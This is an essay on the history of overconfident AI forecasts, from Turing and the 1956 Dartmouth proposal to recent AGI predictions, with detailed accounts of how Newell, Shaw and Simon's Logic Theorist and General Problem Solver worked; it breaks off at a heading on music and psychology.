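# Overpromising in AI, from early search programs to claims of imminent AGI

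## Terms, and the forecasts in order of date

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, playing games or understanding language. It got its name in 1955. Almost from the start, some of its leading researchers publicly predicted how soon machines would match people, and many gave a number of years. An overpromise is a public forecast of this sort that stated or clearly implied a date and had not come true by then.

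*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a field that alternates between "AI springs" of bold prediction and heavy investment and "AI winters" in which confidence and funding decline. In a short study for a philanthropic funder, Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether people should adjust their own forecasts to correct for patterns in the old ones. Answering that question requires scoring the old forecasts fairly, which depends on what the forecasters meant.

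### Search, rules and learning

Much early AI treated a problem as a search. The programmer describes a starting position, the legal steps from any position and a test for success, and the program tries sequences of steps until one passes the test. The steps might be moves in chess or rules of inference in a proof. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) noted in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that a machine able to check answers can try all of them in order, but that this is inefficient. Heuristic search adds rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try first. A computer scientist interviewed by Darrach (1970) in *Shaky, the first electronic person* compared the older trial and error to finding a name in an unalphabetised city telephone book. Programs using the method of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, first narrowed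 the search to a likely category and then accepted a good answer instead of a perfect one. Search through a tree of possible moves began with games and, according to Brooks in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, became the key to almost all the early experiments in other areas.

Other programs relied on hand-written symbolic rules. A person writes knowledge down as explicit statements (if the engine turns over but will not start, check the fuel), and the program works out what follows in a given case. McCarthy and colleagues speculated that a large part of human thought is the manipulation of words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, though they admitted that nobody had yet made the idea precise or worked out examples. Newell and Simon later generalized a similar idea as the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a physical symbol system, which is much like a digital computer,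 has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", without needing a body or brain-like parts. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists in a narrow field, brought the approach into industry. Programs often combined rules with search, since a program with many applicable rules has to choose which to apply next.

In learning from data, the programmer sets up a model with many adjustable numbers instead of writing rules, and a training procedure alters the numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks, which are loosely based on the wiring of the brain, are the best-known case. They are as old as the other approaches, and "neuron nets" had their own heading in the 1955 proposal. They moved to the centre of the field only around 2010, when, as Mitchell recounts, researchers had huge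 datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* includes a table contrasting twentieth-century AI, in which people formulated the rules and coded knowledge explicitly, with current AI, in which the system trains on a mass of data and its knowledge is spread across the strengths of the network's connections.

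### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The term is newer than the goal. The roboticist Brooks wrote in 2018 that AI researchers had always pursued general intelligence, and that several separate groups had adopted the name AGI but shared very little in their methods or measures of progress.

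Both "nearly all" and "intellectual work" are open to interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, lists eight definitions. One, from OpenAI's charter, requires systems to do "most economically valuable work" at human level or better. A stricter one requires them to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities and gives a percentage score, which was 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with no comparison to a person.

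The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain even the first term in two very different ways. Their summary describes machines that outperform humans at every task, while their chapter on definitions describes systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

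Forecasters may also have different events in mind. A capability may exist inside one company well before it appears in widely used products, and its effects on jobs or productivity may take longer still. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus, which pool many people's predictions, have to set concrete criteria so that questions can be settled. This makes their definitions narrower and easier to meet, and Sarma and colleagues think that this probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

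### Kinds of claim, and how to score them

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was joint work with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) includes long extracts. Simon made two quite different kinds of claim within a few sentences.

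One forecast was a dated claim about a single task. He said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A reader can check this from the date and the name of the champion. Some of his other ten-year predictions also require judgment, since somebody has to decide whether a new theorem is "important" or whether critics have accepted a computer's music as having real aesthetic value.

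The other was a claim of generality. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Because "a visible future" has no end date, the claim can never be overdue. It also went far beyond the evidence, as Simon partly conceded when he warned his audience that successful programs of this type were "still very few".

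Some forecasts set a date for general intelligence, so they are as broad as the undated claim but also have a deadline. Mitchell quotes Simon as predicting in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine with human ability that would learn how it was built, design a better machine and so set off an explosive development in science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

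These claims should be kept apart because the success or failure of one is little evidence about another. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. But programmers achieved this with techniques that, according to the Communications of the ACM column, had little bearing on other tasks, so even a win in 1967 would not have settled the claim of generality.

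To score a forecast, one has to know what its author claimed, by when, under whose definition, and what had happened by then. Many forecasts don't make even the claim clear. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasting exercises and found that the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge for accuracy.

The definition used to judge a forecast has to be the forecaster's own, and it has to stay fixed. Elon Musk said in 2019 that within a year Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving. Mitchell counts that as a miss "despite attempts to redefine" the phrase. Keeping the definition fixed also protects forecasters from critics who later demand more than the forecast claimed. A forecast that comes true late has still missed its date, but a delay of a few years should be recorded differently from a complete failure. The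 same test applies to forecasts that machines would not manage something by a given date, some of which have also failed.

Forecasts should also be judged by how confidently they were made. Good introduced his predicted date of 1978 with "for what it is worth" and added that his expectations might be wrong, so his error is less serious than if he had promised the date outright. A median date, such as 2047 in the researchers' survey, is a weaker claim still, because it means the respondents considered the event as likely to come after that year as before it.

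The wording of forecasts changes as people repeat them. According to the Communications of the ACM column, Simon predicted in 1960 that general-purpose superhuman intelligence would arrive within a decade. Mitchell quotes him directly as saying twenty years, so 1980 is the better due date. The most famous forecast by Marvin Minsky of MIT, who co-wrote the 1955 proposal with three others, comes from a magazine reporter. Darrach quoted him in 1970 as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The definition is unusually vivid (the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics), but the same article gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, so a quotation from it deserves some caution.

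### Turing in 1950, Dartmouth in 1955

Alan Turing, a British mathematician, made one of the most exact forecasts in the record. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In its basic form, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator tries to tell which is which, and the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

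Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. The machine would therefore have to fool interrogators at least three times in ten. Guessing alone would give them a 50 per cent chance of being right. He specified storage of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he used for comparison.

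Brooks reverses Turing's percentage, reporting that he gave the computer a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person, more than double what Turing claimed. Brooks also interprets Turing as predicting a machine that thinks as well as a human by 2000, but Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing separately predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He defended publishing such beliefs by arguing that conjectures do no harm as long as the author distinguishes them from proved facts.

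By the 1990s chatbots were competing for prize money in regular contests modelled on the game. The Communications of the ACM column quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as saying that most internet chatbots used only canned scripts and keywords. That suggests chatbots were still some way from Turing's mark in 2000, though only a count of interrogators' mistakes over five-minute sessions could show whether they were.

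The Dartmouth proposal is much harder to score. John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Minsky (then at Harvard), Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote the proposal, which is dated 31 August 1955 and brought the phrase "artificial intelligence" into use. They wanted ten people for two months in the summer of 1956. McCarthy had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for funding earlier in 1955, and the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop* records that the foundation's Robert Morison was unsure whether it would pay for such a visionary project.

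The study was to start from the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to get machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. McCarthy and colleagues expected that a well-chosen group, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. They wrote that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Brooks points out that the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

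The conjecture is a general claim with no date, and it is cautious because "in principle" doesn't commit anyone to building a machine. The hope for the summer has a date but no measure of success. One good result on one of the problems could count as a significant advance, and the proposal doesn't define intelligence or describe what the results should look like. It did not promise to solve AI in a summer, though some readers cite it that way. It was optimistic in expecting ten people to make a significant advance on problems of that size in two months. At the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, McCarthy's summary was that "AI was harder than we thought".

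### Forecasts from 1950 to 2026

Where a speaker gave a number of years, the due date is the year of the forecast plus that number.

| Speaker | Year | Claim | Date due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | After five minutes, an average interrogator has at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly | About 2000 | Turing |
| McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon | 1955 | A significant advance on at least one problem such as language, abstraction or self-improvement | Summer 1956 | McCarthy and colleagues |
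| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Conversable Economist |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Mitchell |
| Claude Shannon | 1961 | A laboratory produces something not too far from the robots of science fiction | 1971–1976 | Mitchell |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines set off an explosive development in science | 1978 | Good |
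| Marvin Minsky, as a reporter quoted him | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Darrach |
| Vernor Vinge, computer scientist and novelist | 1993 | The "singularity": machines reach human intelligence and design more powerful successors | 2005–2030 | Communications of the ACM |
| Shane Legg, later co-founder of DeepMind | 2008 | AI passes human level | Mid-2020s | Mitchell |
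| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | 2019 | Over a million Tesla cars have full self-driving | 2020 | Mitchell |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 2024 | General-purpose superhuman intelligence (the column's paraphrase) | 2028–2029 | Communications of the ACM |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | The same | 2025–2026 | Communications of the ACM |
| Metaculus forecasters (median) | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |

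## How heuristic search worked and why it looked universal

When Simon made his predictions in November 1957, he had a working program that proved theorems in logic and a month-old flowchart for a second program meant to work in any subject. He and Newell built both programs with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both programs treated a problem as a search, and how that search worked explains why well-informed people thought the method might have no limits.

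### States, operators and goals

In search, a position is called a state, and a legal step from one state to another is called an operator. The goal may be one particular state or any state that passes a test.

Anderson (1993) illustrates these terms with a maze and with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the puzzle, the states are the arrangements of disks on pegs, and the operators are the moves. Each operator has a condition and an effect. In the maze, a person can move between two places only if a path connects them, and the move changes the person's location.

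"State" can mean either the real disks or a coded description of them, and Newell and Simon, who worked with computers, usually meant the description. Their programs searched among expressions in a notation that a person had designed. Three disks on three pegs have only 27 possible arrangements, few enough to map on a sheet of paper, but ten disks have 59,049. Most interesting problems have far too many states to list, so a program has to choose which ones to visit.

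### The Logic Theorist

The three men began with chess, moved to geometry and then settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logical axioms. They called their program the Logic Theorist. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Simon worked through its steps by hand on 15 December 1955, and it produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956.

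*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes how the program worked and what it proved. The program had the axioms of *Principia* and rules for deriving one true expression from another. It could substitute an expression for a variable throughout a formula, or replace a connective such as "implies" with its definition. It could also derive "B" from "A" and "A implies B" (detachment), and "A implies C" from "A implies B" and "B implies C" (chaining).

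These rules allow an enormous number of derivations, nearly all of them useless for proving any particular theorem. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B". If it found one, it took A as a new problem, since proving A would then prove B. Chaining produced new problems in a similar way. The program kept a list of these problems and applied the same methods to each, until it reached one it could solve by substitution in an axiom or a stored theorem.

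Newell and his co-authors work through the proof of "p implies p". The program first looked for a stored theorem that it could turn into this expression by substitution, and found none. It then tried detachment, which left it with the task of proving p. That was hopeless, because p stands for any statement, true or false. Later it tried chaining. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

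In the main experiment, they gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in their printed order, and it stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, or 73 per cent. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional proof step.

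The program relied on selective search rather than raw speed. Its computer, RAND's JOHNNIAC, performed about 15,000 operations a second, and Newell and colleagues estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised as an alternative would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. Much of the saving came from a similarity test, which compared simple features of the formulas, such as the number of different variables, before the program attempted a substitution. As a result, it tried substitution in only about a tenth of the stored theorems.

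Two further experiments showed how much the result depended on which theorems were in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. It failed with only the axioms, but succeeded in fifteen minutes when Theorem 2.03 was added. Whitehead and Russell had arranged their theorems so that earlier ones help with later ones, and some of the credit for the 38 proofs belongs to that arrangement. Extra theorems could also slow the search. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory, because the program explored so many dead ends, and about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one well-chosen theorem.

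Newell and his colleagues argued that problem solving had seemed mysterious because people couldn't see how simple processes could combine to solve a complex problem. They held that their theory removed the mystery by showing that a successful problem solver needs nothing beyond such processes. This was a fair claim about proofs in elementary logic, which the Logic Theorist did find. But they applied it to problem solvers in general, and their evidence came from one chapter of one book. In the same article, they describe the program as mainly solving problems, not learning how to solve them, and list the acquisition of new methods among the kinds of human learning it lacked.

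### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's rules of thumb were closely tied to logic. For their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), the three men asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and studied the transcripts. The students seemed to work towards the goal more directly than the Logic Theorist did, choosing each step for what it would contribute. Laird and Rosenbloom date the first GPS flowchart to October 1957. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the program at a Unesco conference in Paris in June 1959, and their paper appeared the next month in Computers and Automation (1959).

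Its main method was means-ends analysis. In outline, the program did the following.

1. Compare the present object with the goal. If they are the same, stop.
2. If they differ, pick the most important difference.
3. Look up an operator that affects this kind of difference.
4. If the operator applies to the present object, apply it. If it does not, set a subgoal of changing the object into a form that the operator accepts, and start again at step 1 with that subgoal.
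5. Take the new object back to step 1 and compare it with the original goal.

If a subgoal failed, or looked no easier than the goal it was supposed to serve, GPS went back and tried another operator.

Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of a traveller who wants to get from Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The difference is over 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. But the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so the flight is not yet possible. Getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals, and the traveller handles each the same way. Choosing the flight before checking whether it is possible is useful here because the traveller learns from it what has to happen first.

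### The published logic example

The simplest example in Computers and Automation is a short derivation in logic. GPS has to turn R·(¬P⊃Q) ("R, and if not P then Q") into (Q∨P)·R ("Q or P, and R").

It has twelve rules, of which three come up:

- Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", so that A·B becomes B·A.
- Rule 5 turns A∨B into ¬(¬A·¬B), or the reverse.
- Rule 6 turns A⊃B into ¬A∨B, or the reverse.

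The published trace has sixteen goals. The "input form" of a rule is the pattern that an expression must fit before the rule applies.

| Goal | What GPS attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R | R is on the wrong side: a difference of position |
| 2 | Reduce the difference of position | The table suggests Rule 1 |
| 3 | Apply Rule 1 to the whole expression | GPS must check that the rule fits |
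| 4 | Transform the expression into the input form of Rule 1 | It fits; the new expression is (¬P⊃Q)·R |
| 5 | Transform (¬P⊃Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | The left part has ⊃ where the goal has ∨: a difference of connective |
| 6 | Reduce the difference of connective | The table suggests Rule 5 |
| 7 | Apply Rule 5 to the left part | GPS must check that the rule fits |
| 8 | Transform the left part into the input form of Rule 5 | It does not fit, because the connective is again wrong |
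| 9 | Reduce this new difference of connective | GPS rejects the goal as no easier than goal 6, and turns to Rule 6 |
| 10 | Apply Rule 6 to the left part | GPS must check that the rule fits |
| 11 | Transform the left part into the input form of Rule 6 | It fits; the new expression is (P∨Q)·R |
| 12 | Transform (P∨Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order: a difference of position |
| 13 | Reduce the difference of position | The table suggests Rule 1 |
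| 14 | Apply Rule 1 to the left part | GPS must check that the rule fits |
| 15 | Transform the left part into the input form of Rule 1 | It fits; the new expression is (Q∨P)·R |
| 16 | Transform (Q∨P)·R into (Q∨P)·R | They are identical, and the derivation is complete |

At goal 11, Rule 6 strictly gives ¬¬P∨Q, which simplifies to P∨Q because the two negations cancel. The finished derivation has only three steps: swap, replace the connective, and swap again.

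GPS's designers ranked a difference between whole expressions above any difference within their parts, so the program dealt with the misplaced R before the wrong connective. The ranking also explains goal 9. To use Rule 5, GPS would first have had to remove a difference of connective, but removing that difference was the reason for using Rule 5. Without a test for this, the program could have got stuck in a loop.

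The trace makes the search look tidier than it usually was. Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted in *Computers and Automation* that they had concentrated on the correct path for lack of space, and that their examples did not properly convey the amount of trial and error.

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. To make up for this, GPS's designers added a planning method that drops some details, solves the simpler problem that remains and uses its solution as a guide. In logic, GPS ignored the connectives and the order of the symbols, so that (R⊃¬P)·(¬R⊃Q) became (PR)(QR). The first plan it produced for this problem failed when GPS restored the details, but the second worked. Planning helps because the number of sequences to examine generally grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are a billion sequences of nine steps, but only 3,000 to examine if the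 problem is split into three separate problems of three steps each. The designers called the method "very powerful", but warned that a plan might be impossible to carry out.

### Why the method looked universal

None of the five steps of means-ends analysis refers to logic. The designers kept the general procedure in one part of the program and the facts about a particular subject in another, and in Computers and Automation they gave this separation as their reason for calling the program "general". In a passage that Laird and Rosenbloom quote, Newell later described GPS as the first program with "pretensions to generality" and gave the same reason.

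Many problems seemed to have this form. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In integral calculus, the objects are mathematical expressions and the operators are the rules of algebra and calculus. Even writing a computer program can be described this way. The objects are the possible contents of the machine's memory, the operators are its instructions, and the programmer has to find a sequence of instructions that leads from one state of memory to another. If GPS could work with objects, differences and operators in general, it appeared to need only a new set of definitions for each subject.

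Some evidence for this view came from outside logic. The designers wrote definitions for trigonometry and published a trace in which the same procedure shows, in 33 goals, that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. They reported that GPS could already simplify algebraic expressions and, with a table of integrals, integrate fairly simple ones.

Means-ends analysis also seemed to fit everyday life. To introduce it, the designers of GPS imagined a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his situation and his goal is distance, and a car changes distance. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can phone the shop. People often reason this way, which made the method a plausible account of human thought. Based on this example, the designers saw "some hope" that GPS might be capable of the common-sense thinking most people rely on every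 day.

But the example was only an illustration, and GPS had not solved it. Someone would have had to tell the program that cars reduce distance, that a dead battery stops a car and that repair shops sell batteries, along with any facts needed for other situations. Stating a problem as a search is also much easier than solving it by searching. The chess formulation is correct, but the paper notes that no chess or draughts program had yet made essential use of breaking goals into easier subgoals. It adds that chess would need a new type of goal, because features of a position, such as control of the centre, matter more than differences from a desired position.

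### What people had to supply

For the logic problems, people wrote the notation and all twelve rules. They defined six types of difference, such as a missing variable or a wrong connective, and ranked them by difficulty. In the published example, they also gave GPS a table linking each difference to the rules that affect it. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought a program could easily work out this table by comparing the two sides of each rule, and they were probably right for rules as regular as these.

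Adapting GPS to trigonometry took more than a new list of formulas. In logic, GPS had to reorder and regroup terms one rule at a time. For trigonometry, the designers built reordering and regrouping into the notation, so two of the six differences could no longer arise. They also replaced the simple table with a procedure that compared an expression with what each operator would produce. These choices were sensible, but people had made them by thinking about what makes trigonometry hard. The designers acknowledged that GPS would eventually need to learn tricks like "reduce everything to sines and cosines" for itself.

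Another puzzle that Newell and Simon studied shows how much of a solution lies in the representation. The solver must replace each letter with a digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that the puzzle becomes easier if the states record the carries between columns and whether each letter is odd or even. A person who thinks of tracking odd and even numbers has already done part of the work. Laird and Rosenbloom list the need for a programmer to formulate the problem as one of GPS's weaknesses, since knowing which operators to include and which aspects of a situation to ignore is "a key insight in solving any problem". The work on GPS never addressed that choice directly, although both Newell and Simon worked on it later.

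George Ernst, who worked on GPS with Newell, carried out the widest test of the program. *GPS* (Ernst and Newell, 1969), a book that grew out of a 1966 thesis, applied it to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, measuring out water with two jugs, continuing a series of letters and parsing a sentence. This range was broad for a single program, and it supports the claim that the procedure did not depend on logic.

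Most of the tasks were tiny, however. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A state consists of the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the near bank and the position of the boat, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and the rules exclude several. Another task, about turning over three coins, has only eight arrangements of heads and tails. A person could solve either by listing every state. The puzzles also come with their objects, legal moves and goals already defined. The reference article *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* describes GPS as limited to "well-defined" problems of this sort, such as proofs, word puzzles and chess.

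In *Allen Newell* (2024), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Simon recalls that after the first burst of programs, Newell increasingly worked on the inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind. Means-ends analysis remained in use, and Laird and Rosenbloom call it a staple of later planning programs.

### The hypotheses of 1976

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon turned the ideas behind these programs into two hypotheses about intelligence.

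Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis was that a symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. A symbol system contains physical patterns, called symbols, that it can combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. A computer running GPS is one example, with the formulas of logic as its expressions. Newell and Simon meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that people can organize any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They took general intelligence to have the same scope as human action.

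Under the heuristic search hypothesis, such a system solves problems by representing possible solutions as symbol structures, then generating and gradually modifying these structures until one meets the test for a solution. The Logic Theorist and GPS both fit this description. Newell and Simon interpreted what people had said while thinking aloud as evidence that much human problem solving fit it too.

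They presented both as empirical hypotheses, and two decades of working programs counted in favour of both. But a program that plays chess or proves theorems shows only that symbols and search suffice for that task. The claim that they suffice for general intelligence is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed system was too small or that nobody had yet found the right way to organize it, and the hypothesis set no date by which anyone should have found it.

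## The forecasts of 1957 to 1970 and what became of them

Newell and Simon's hypotheses of 1976 had no deadline, but in a banquet address in November 1957 Simon had predicted that computers would do four things within ten years. Over the next thirteen years, he and other leading researchers also put dates, or at least rough time limits, on much broader claims.

### The address of November 1957

Simon's audience worked in operations research, which applies mathematics to practical problems such as scheduling production. He told them that their methods had so far handled only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. For example, someone drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. But he said researchers had begun to use computers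 on these problems too, and programmers could now make any large, fast computer show intuition, insight and learning.

He admitted that these were "very strong assertions" and offered a short list of programs in support. Besides the Logic Theorist, the extracts in Conversable Economist mention a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one that played a fair game of draughts and several that knew the rudiments of chess. On the strength of these, and of the speed of research, he predicted that within ten years:

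1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

Simon followed the list immediately with the undated claim about the range of the human mind, and returned to it in his closing lines. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes those lines, in which he said the way was open to deal scientifically with ill-structured problems and so "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind".

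Two of the four predictions fit that ambition badly. Chess and theorem proving have exact rules and a clear test of success, so a computer could master both and still be unable to help with a sick-leave policy. Simon rejected this distinction, arguing in 1973 that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that ill-structured ones need no new kind of process. Gigerenzer and Goldstein disagree in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, pointing out that in chess the pieces, rules and goal are known and never change, whereas in most human affairs the rules are ambiguous and people can renegotiate or break them.

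### Bellman's letter and the reply

The journal Operations Research published the address early in 1958. On 20 March it received a letter of objection from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where much of the work on the Logic Theorist had taken place. In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) offered a "Principle of Optimism", "Never make negative predictions", to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in his own time and country.

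The joke works because a prediction that machines will never do something is refuted once a machine does it, while delay alone can't refute a prediction that they eventually will. Simon gave up that protection by setting a date for his four predictions.

Bellman also thought it "irresponsible" to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully stating what those words mean for a machine. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) read the letter as charging that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they answered each charge in turn. They wrote that they had used "thinking", "learning" and "creating" to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

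That answer removed the ambiguity but made the claim harder to defend. When people say a student has learned logic, they usually mean the student has learned new methods as well as new facts. The Logic Theorist stored the theorems it proved, but its designers conceded in print that same year that it could not learn new methods.

### Chess

Simon had a reason for choosing chess. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected the principles behind great chess to underlie all intelligent behaviour. On that view, a champion chess program would have been most of the way to general intelligence.

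Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later did his doctorate on computer chess at Carnegie Mellon, read the articles on Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program and laughed at the prediction, because he saw nothing close to even master-level play. The program had never played a tournament game. Berliner was right about its play, but he misdated the address to 1956 in his account, which he wrote decades later in a tribute that Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces.

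In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in New York. According to Scientific American, it was the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a six-game match. Sullivan (1997) noted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to an internet mailing list that October, that no major chess organization had recognized the match as a world title match. Simon's prediction had allowed for rules that kept computers out, so it is fair to count it as fulfilled, 40 years after he made it and 30 years late.

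According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon had also expected a chess program to use the rules of thumb of expert players. He planned to extract these rules and teach them to the computer, which could then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. Deep Blue's programmers relied much more on speed. One of them, Joe Hoane, said of the work, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way."

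Simon disputed this. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata compared the 1997 Deep Blue with the version that had played Kasparov a year earlier. The new machine was twice as fast, but it still had four or five moves to consider at each point after discarding unpromising lines, so the extra speed let it look only about half of one player's move further ahead. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched remarked that it now played differently in different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better evaluation of positions and an ability to recognize patterns of pieces.

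This is a good argument about one year's improvement, though they were partly guessing at what IBM had changed. It doesn't show that knowledge was the main source of the machine's strength. By their own figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, the average time for a move, while a human player almost certainly considers no more than 1,000 branches. Deep Blue needed to examine millions of times as many positions as its opponent, which is not how Simon thought a computer would play chess.

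### An important new theorem

The second prediction requires a computer to both discover and prove an important new theorem. The Logic Theorist's results don't qualify, since Whitehead and Russell had already published them.

In 1997, the closest match to the forecast that Sullivan could think of was a proof found the year before by a program at Argonne National Laboratory. It showed that a certain short set of axioms always produces a Boolean algebra, the system that governs "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins of Harvard had asked in the 1930s whether this was true, and mathematicians had failed to settle the question for some 60 years.

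The result was new and the program found the proof, but Robbins had supplied the statement, so the computer did not discover the theorem in the sense that Simon's wording suggests. The theorem's importance is a matter of opinion, and the account Sullivan quotes is the laboratory's own press release. Sullivan also mentions the proofs that four colours are enough for any flat map (the four-colour theorem) and that a geometrical object, the projective plane of order 10, does not exist. Both needed human reasoning as well as computers, so they are weaker candidates than the Robbins proof.

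The same conditions apply to the AI mathematics of 2026. If a proof is written in a formal language, anyone can use a program to check that each step follows from earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced theorem. If neither a program nor an outside mathematician has checked a proof, readers have only the word of whoever announced it that it is correct. Even a full check doesn't establish who chose the problem or whether mathematicians consider it important. A result that met all these conditions would fulfil the prediction almost sixty years after its deadline.

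### Music and psychology

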